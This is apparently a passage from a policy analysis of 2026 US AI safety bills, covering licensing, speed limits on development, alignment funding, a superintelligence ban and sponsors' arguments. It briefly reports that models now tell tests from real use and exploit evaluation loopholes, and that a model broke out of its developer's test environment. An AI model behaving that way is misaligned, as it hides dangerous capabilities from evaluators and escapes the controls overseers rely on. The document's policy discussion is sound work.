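Evaluators also need a standard, and in the July text, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $1 trillion in benefits and might cause a $100 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 0.5 percent, because the expected harm is $500 billion, but fails if the chance is 2 percent, because the expected harm is $2 trillion. Nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

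Tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would then keep such a model off the market, although the model could still do harm inside the laboratory. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict a model in an emergency, but the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. At that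 hearing, uncertainty about the model's safety would favour the developer.

If the technical diagnosis is right and no safe methods exist, strict licensing would work much like a ban, and lenient licensing would give false comfort. If safe methods do exist, regulators could still use either kind of licensing to catch a developer that was too hurried or too greedy to use them.

### Limits on speed

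The race diagnosis leads to a shared limit on the speed of AI development. In "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Companies and countries would still have to agree to use these tools to slow down.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

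Gan's formula gives a rough idea of what such a wait might achieve. A single 90-day pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 66 percent, but the chance would not fall if safety research achieved nothing. Amodei's plan could require several waits as models improved, which would add to the benefit if the research worked.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other two bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Gan's common rule restricts one such input, computing power. The table shows how limiting the share that labs devote to capability research changes the results in the model. The lengths come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

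| Share of compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff period if every lab complies | Chance of catastrophe if every lab complies | If only one of three labs complies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (no limit) | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% | 68% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% | 65% |

The center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. This part of the bill also addresses the technical diagnosis, since automated research could produce systems faster than people could learn to control them.

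Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months, which is as long as the entire takeoff period lasts at full speed in Gan's model.

A speed limit on AI development can work even if the race diagnosis is wrong about why developers hurry, because it would also slow a monopolist or a charity that was hurrying for other reasons. It fails if safety research makes no progress in the extra time, though governments might use that time to negotiate a ban. A limit that bound only American labs could also leave foreign governments racing.

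### Public money for alignment research

If ignorance is the main danger, the direct remedy is to fund research. The profit diagnosis also supports this remedy, because a company that discovers how to align AI makes everyone safer but collects only part of the benefit, so companies have too little reason to look. Publicly funded researchers could publish what they find and study faults that no current customer would notice.

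Money would help much less if the technical diagnosis were wrong and companies were neglecting methods they already had. OpenAI didn't run its own monitor on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it might not have used a second one from a university either.

In Gan's model, racing labs would also lose 26 to 34 percent of the gain from better safety research by going faster. Most of the gain remains, so research is still worth funding during a race, but it works better alongside a speed limit. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills does not include funding for alignment research.

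### A ban on superintelligence

Of these remedies, only a ban could remove most of the residual risk without anyone learning how to align a superintelligence. It would also remove the prize that companies and countries are racing for, if everyone obeyed it.

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry. The libertarian magazine Reason reported that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, in an article whose title claims that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If a ban applies only to superintelligence, regulators may discover a violation too late to act, but if it applies to the steps before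 superintelligence, it will cover some systems that would never have hurt anyone.

If alignment turns out to be manageable, a permanent ban could do great harm. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent 5 percent of those deaths, the ban would lead to 3 million avoidable deaths a year. If the ban also lowered the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points, it would save 240 million lives in expectation, as many as would be lost in 80 years because of the ban. These numbers are invented and ignore future generations, but they illustrate why someone might support a long ban and still want a way to end it.

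Sanders's two proposals also work against each other. A public fund that owned half of the AI industry would lose a lot of money if Congress banned the industry's most valuable future product. Its managers and the people who received its dividends might therefore oppose the ban.

### Charities, start-ups and governments

A safety law based on the profit diagnosis could reasonably focus on companies with large sales, while one based on the technical diagnosis should cover anyone who builds a dangerous system.

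In the July text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act's main duties depend on how much money a developer has taken in and spent over the past three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report when releasing a model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit |
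| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the spending and revenue thresholds. One that had spent $15 billion but taken in $40 million, such as a charity or a start-up that had not yet launched a product, would need neither an audit nor an evaluator, however powerful its model was. The bill's definitions don't settle whether donations count as revenue. The official who runs the scheme could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

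The sponsors were probably trying to spare small businesses rather than favour charities. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But the spending threshold would have spared small businesses even without the revenue test. OpenAI's charity would not exempt it, because the bill counts a developer's money together with its affiliates' money.

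The July text also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A national AI project could therefore create a danger that the law would cover if a company had created it. This exemption is hard to defend under either the technical or the race diagnosis, and the accidents at NASA and in the Soviet Union give reason for caution about it. It may also exist because regulators have difficulty punishing other parts of government.

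The White House accord covers only the six companies that signed it. Liability applies to charities as well as companies, but people can generally sue the federal government only where it has agreed to be sued. A licence or a speed limit could apply equally to every owner if lawmakers based it on the model's capabilities or computing power.

One earlier bill treats government ownership as a possible safeguard. In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal testing programme so that Congress could base regulation on "empirical testing". The Energy Department would examine whether AI systems could become superintelligent and recommend oversight. Nationalisation would be among the options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk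 Evaluation Act*, MIRI welcomed this as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously. MIRI's diagnosis gives little reason to think that a government could manage a superintelligence better than a company could, but a government that owned the laboratories could close them.

### How sponsors make their case

In published statements defending these bills, politicians more often combine distrust of the companies with fear of the technology than attack greed before one audience and warn about loss of control before another. In her office's release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs said of the SAFE AI Act that "No industry gets to police itself", then complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". The release does not use the word "profit".

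Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, said more mildly that companies should show "they've done their homework" and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check it. Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. All three arguments support outside testing, though the first could also support breaking up the companies.

Schiff combined the themes similarly before he introduced the MONITOR Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he warned that developers were losing control of AI agents and compared Congress's inaction to its failure to regulate social media. The comparison is only partly apt, because social media companies knew how to build a less harmful product and had a commercial reason not to, whereas AI companies may not know how to build a safe superintelligence.

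The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act also appealed to rivalry with other countries. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States the global leader in AI. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, another Republican, pointed to a model that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week. She also argued that the country needed both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Someone who holds the race diagnosis would see the ambition to stay ahead as part of the danger, but it may have made the bill easier for Republicans to support.

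Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, gave another reason, to replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. The July version would have stopped states from adding major new duties. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, so sponsors can no longer promise companies a single set of rules.

Opponents can also attack a safety measure by claiming that its backers want to profit from it. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that after Amodei published his plan, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture". Anthropic might well gain from rules that smaller rivals found expensive, so it makes sense to check who would bear the costs. But a 90-day wait would give researchers the same amount of time whatever Amodei's motives were.
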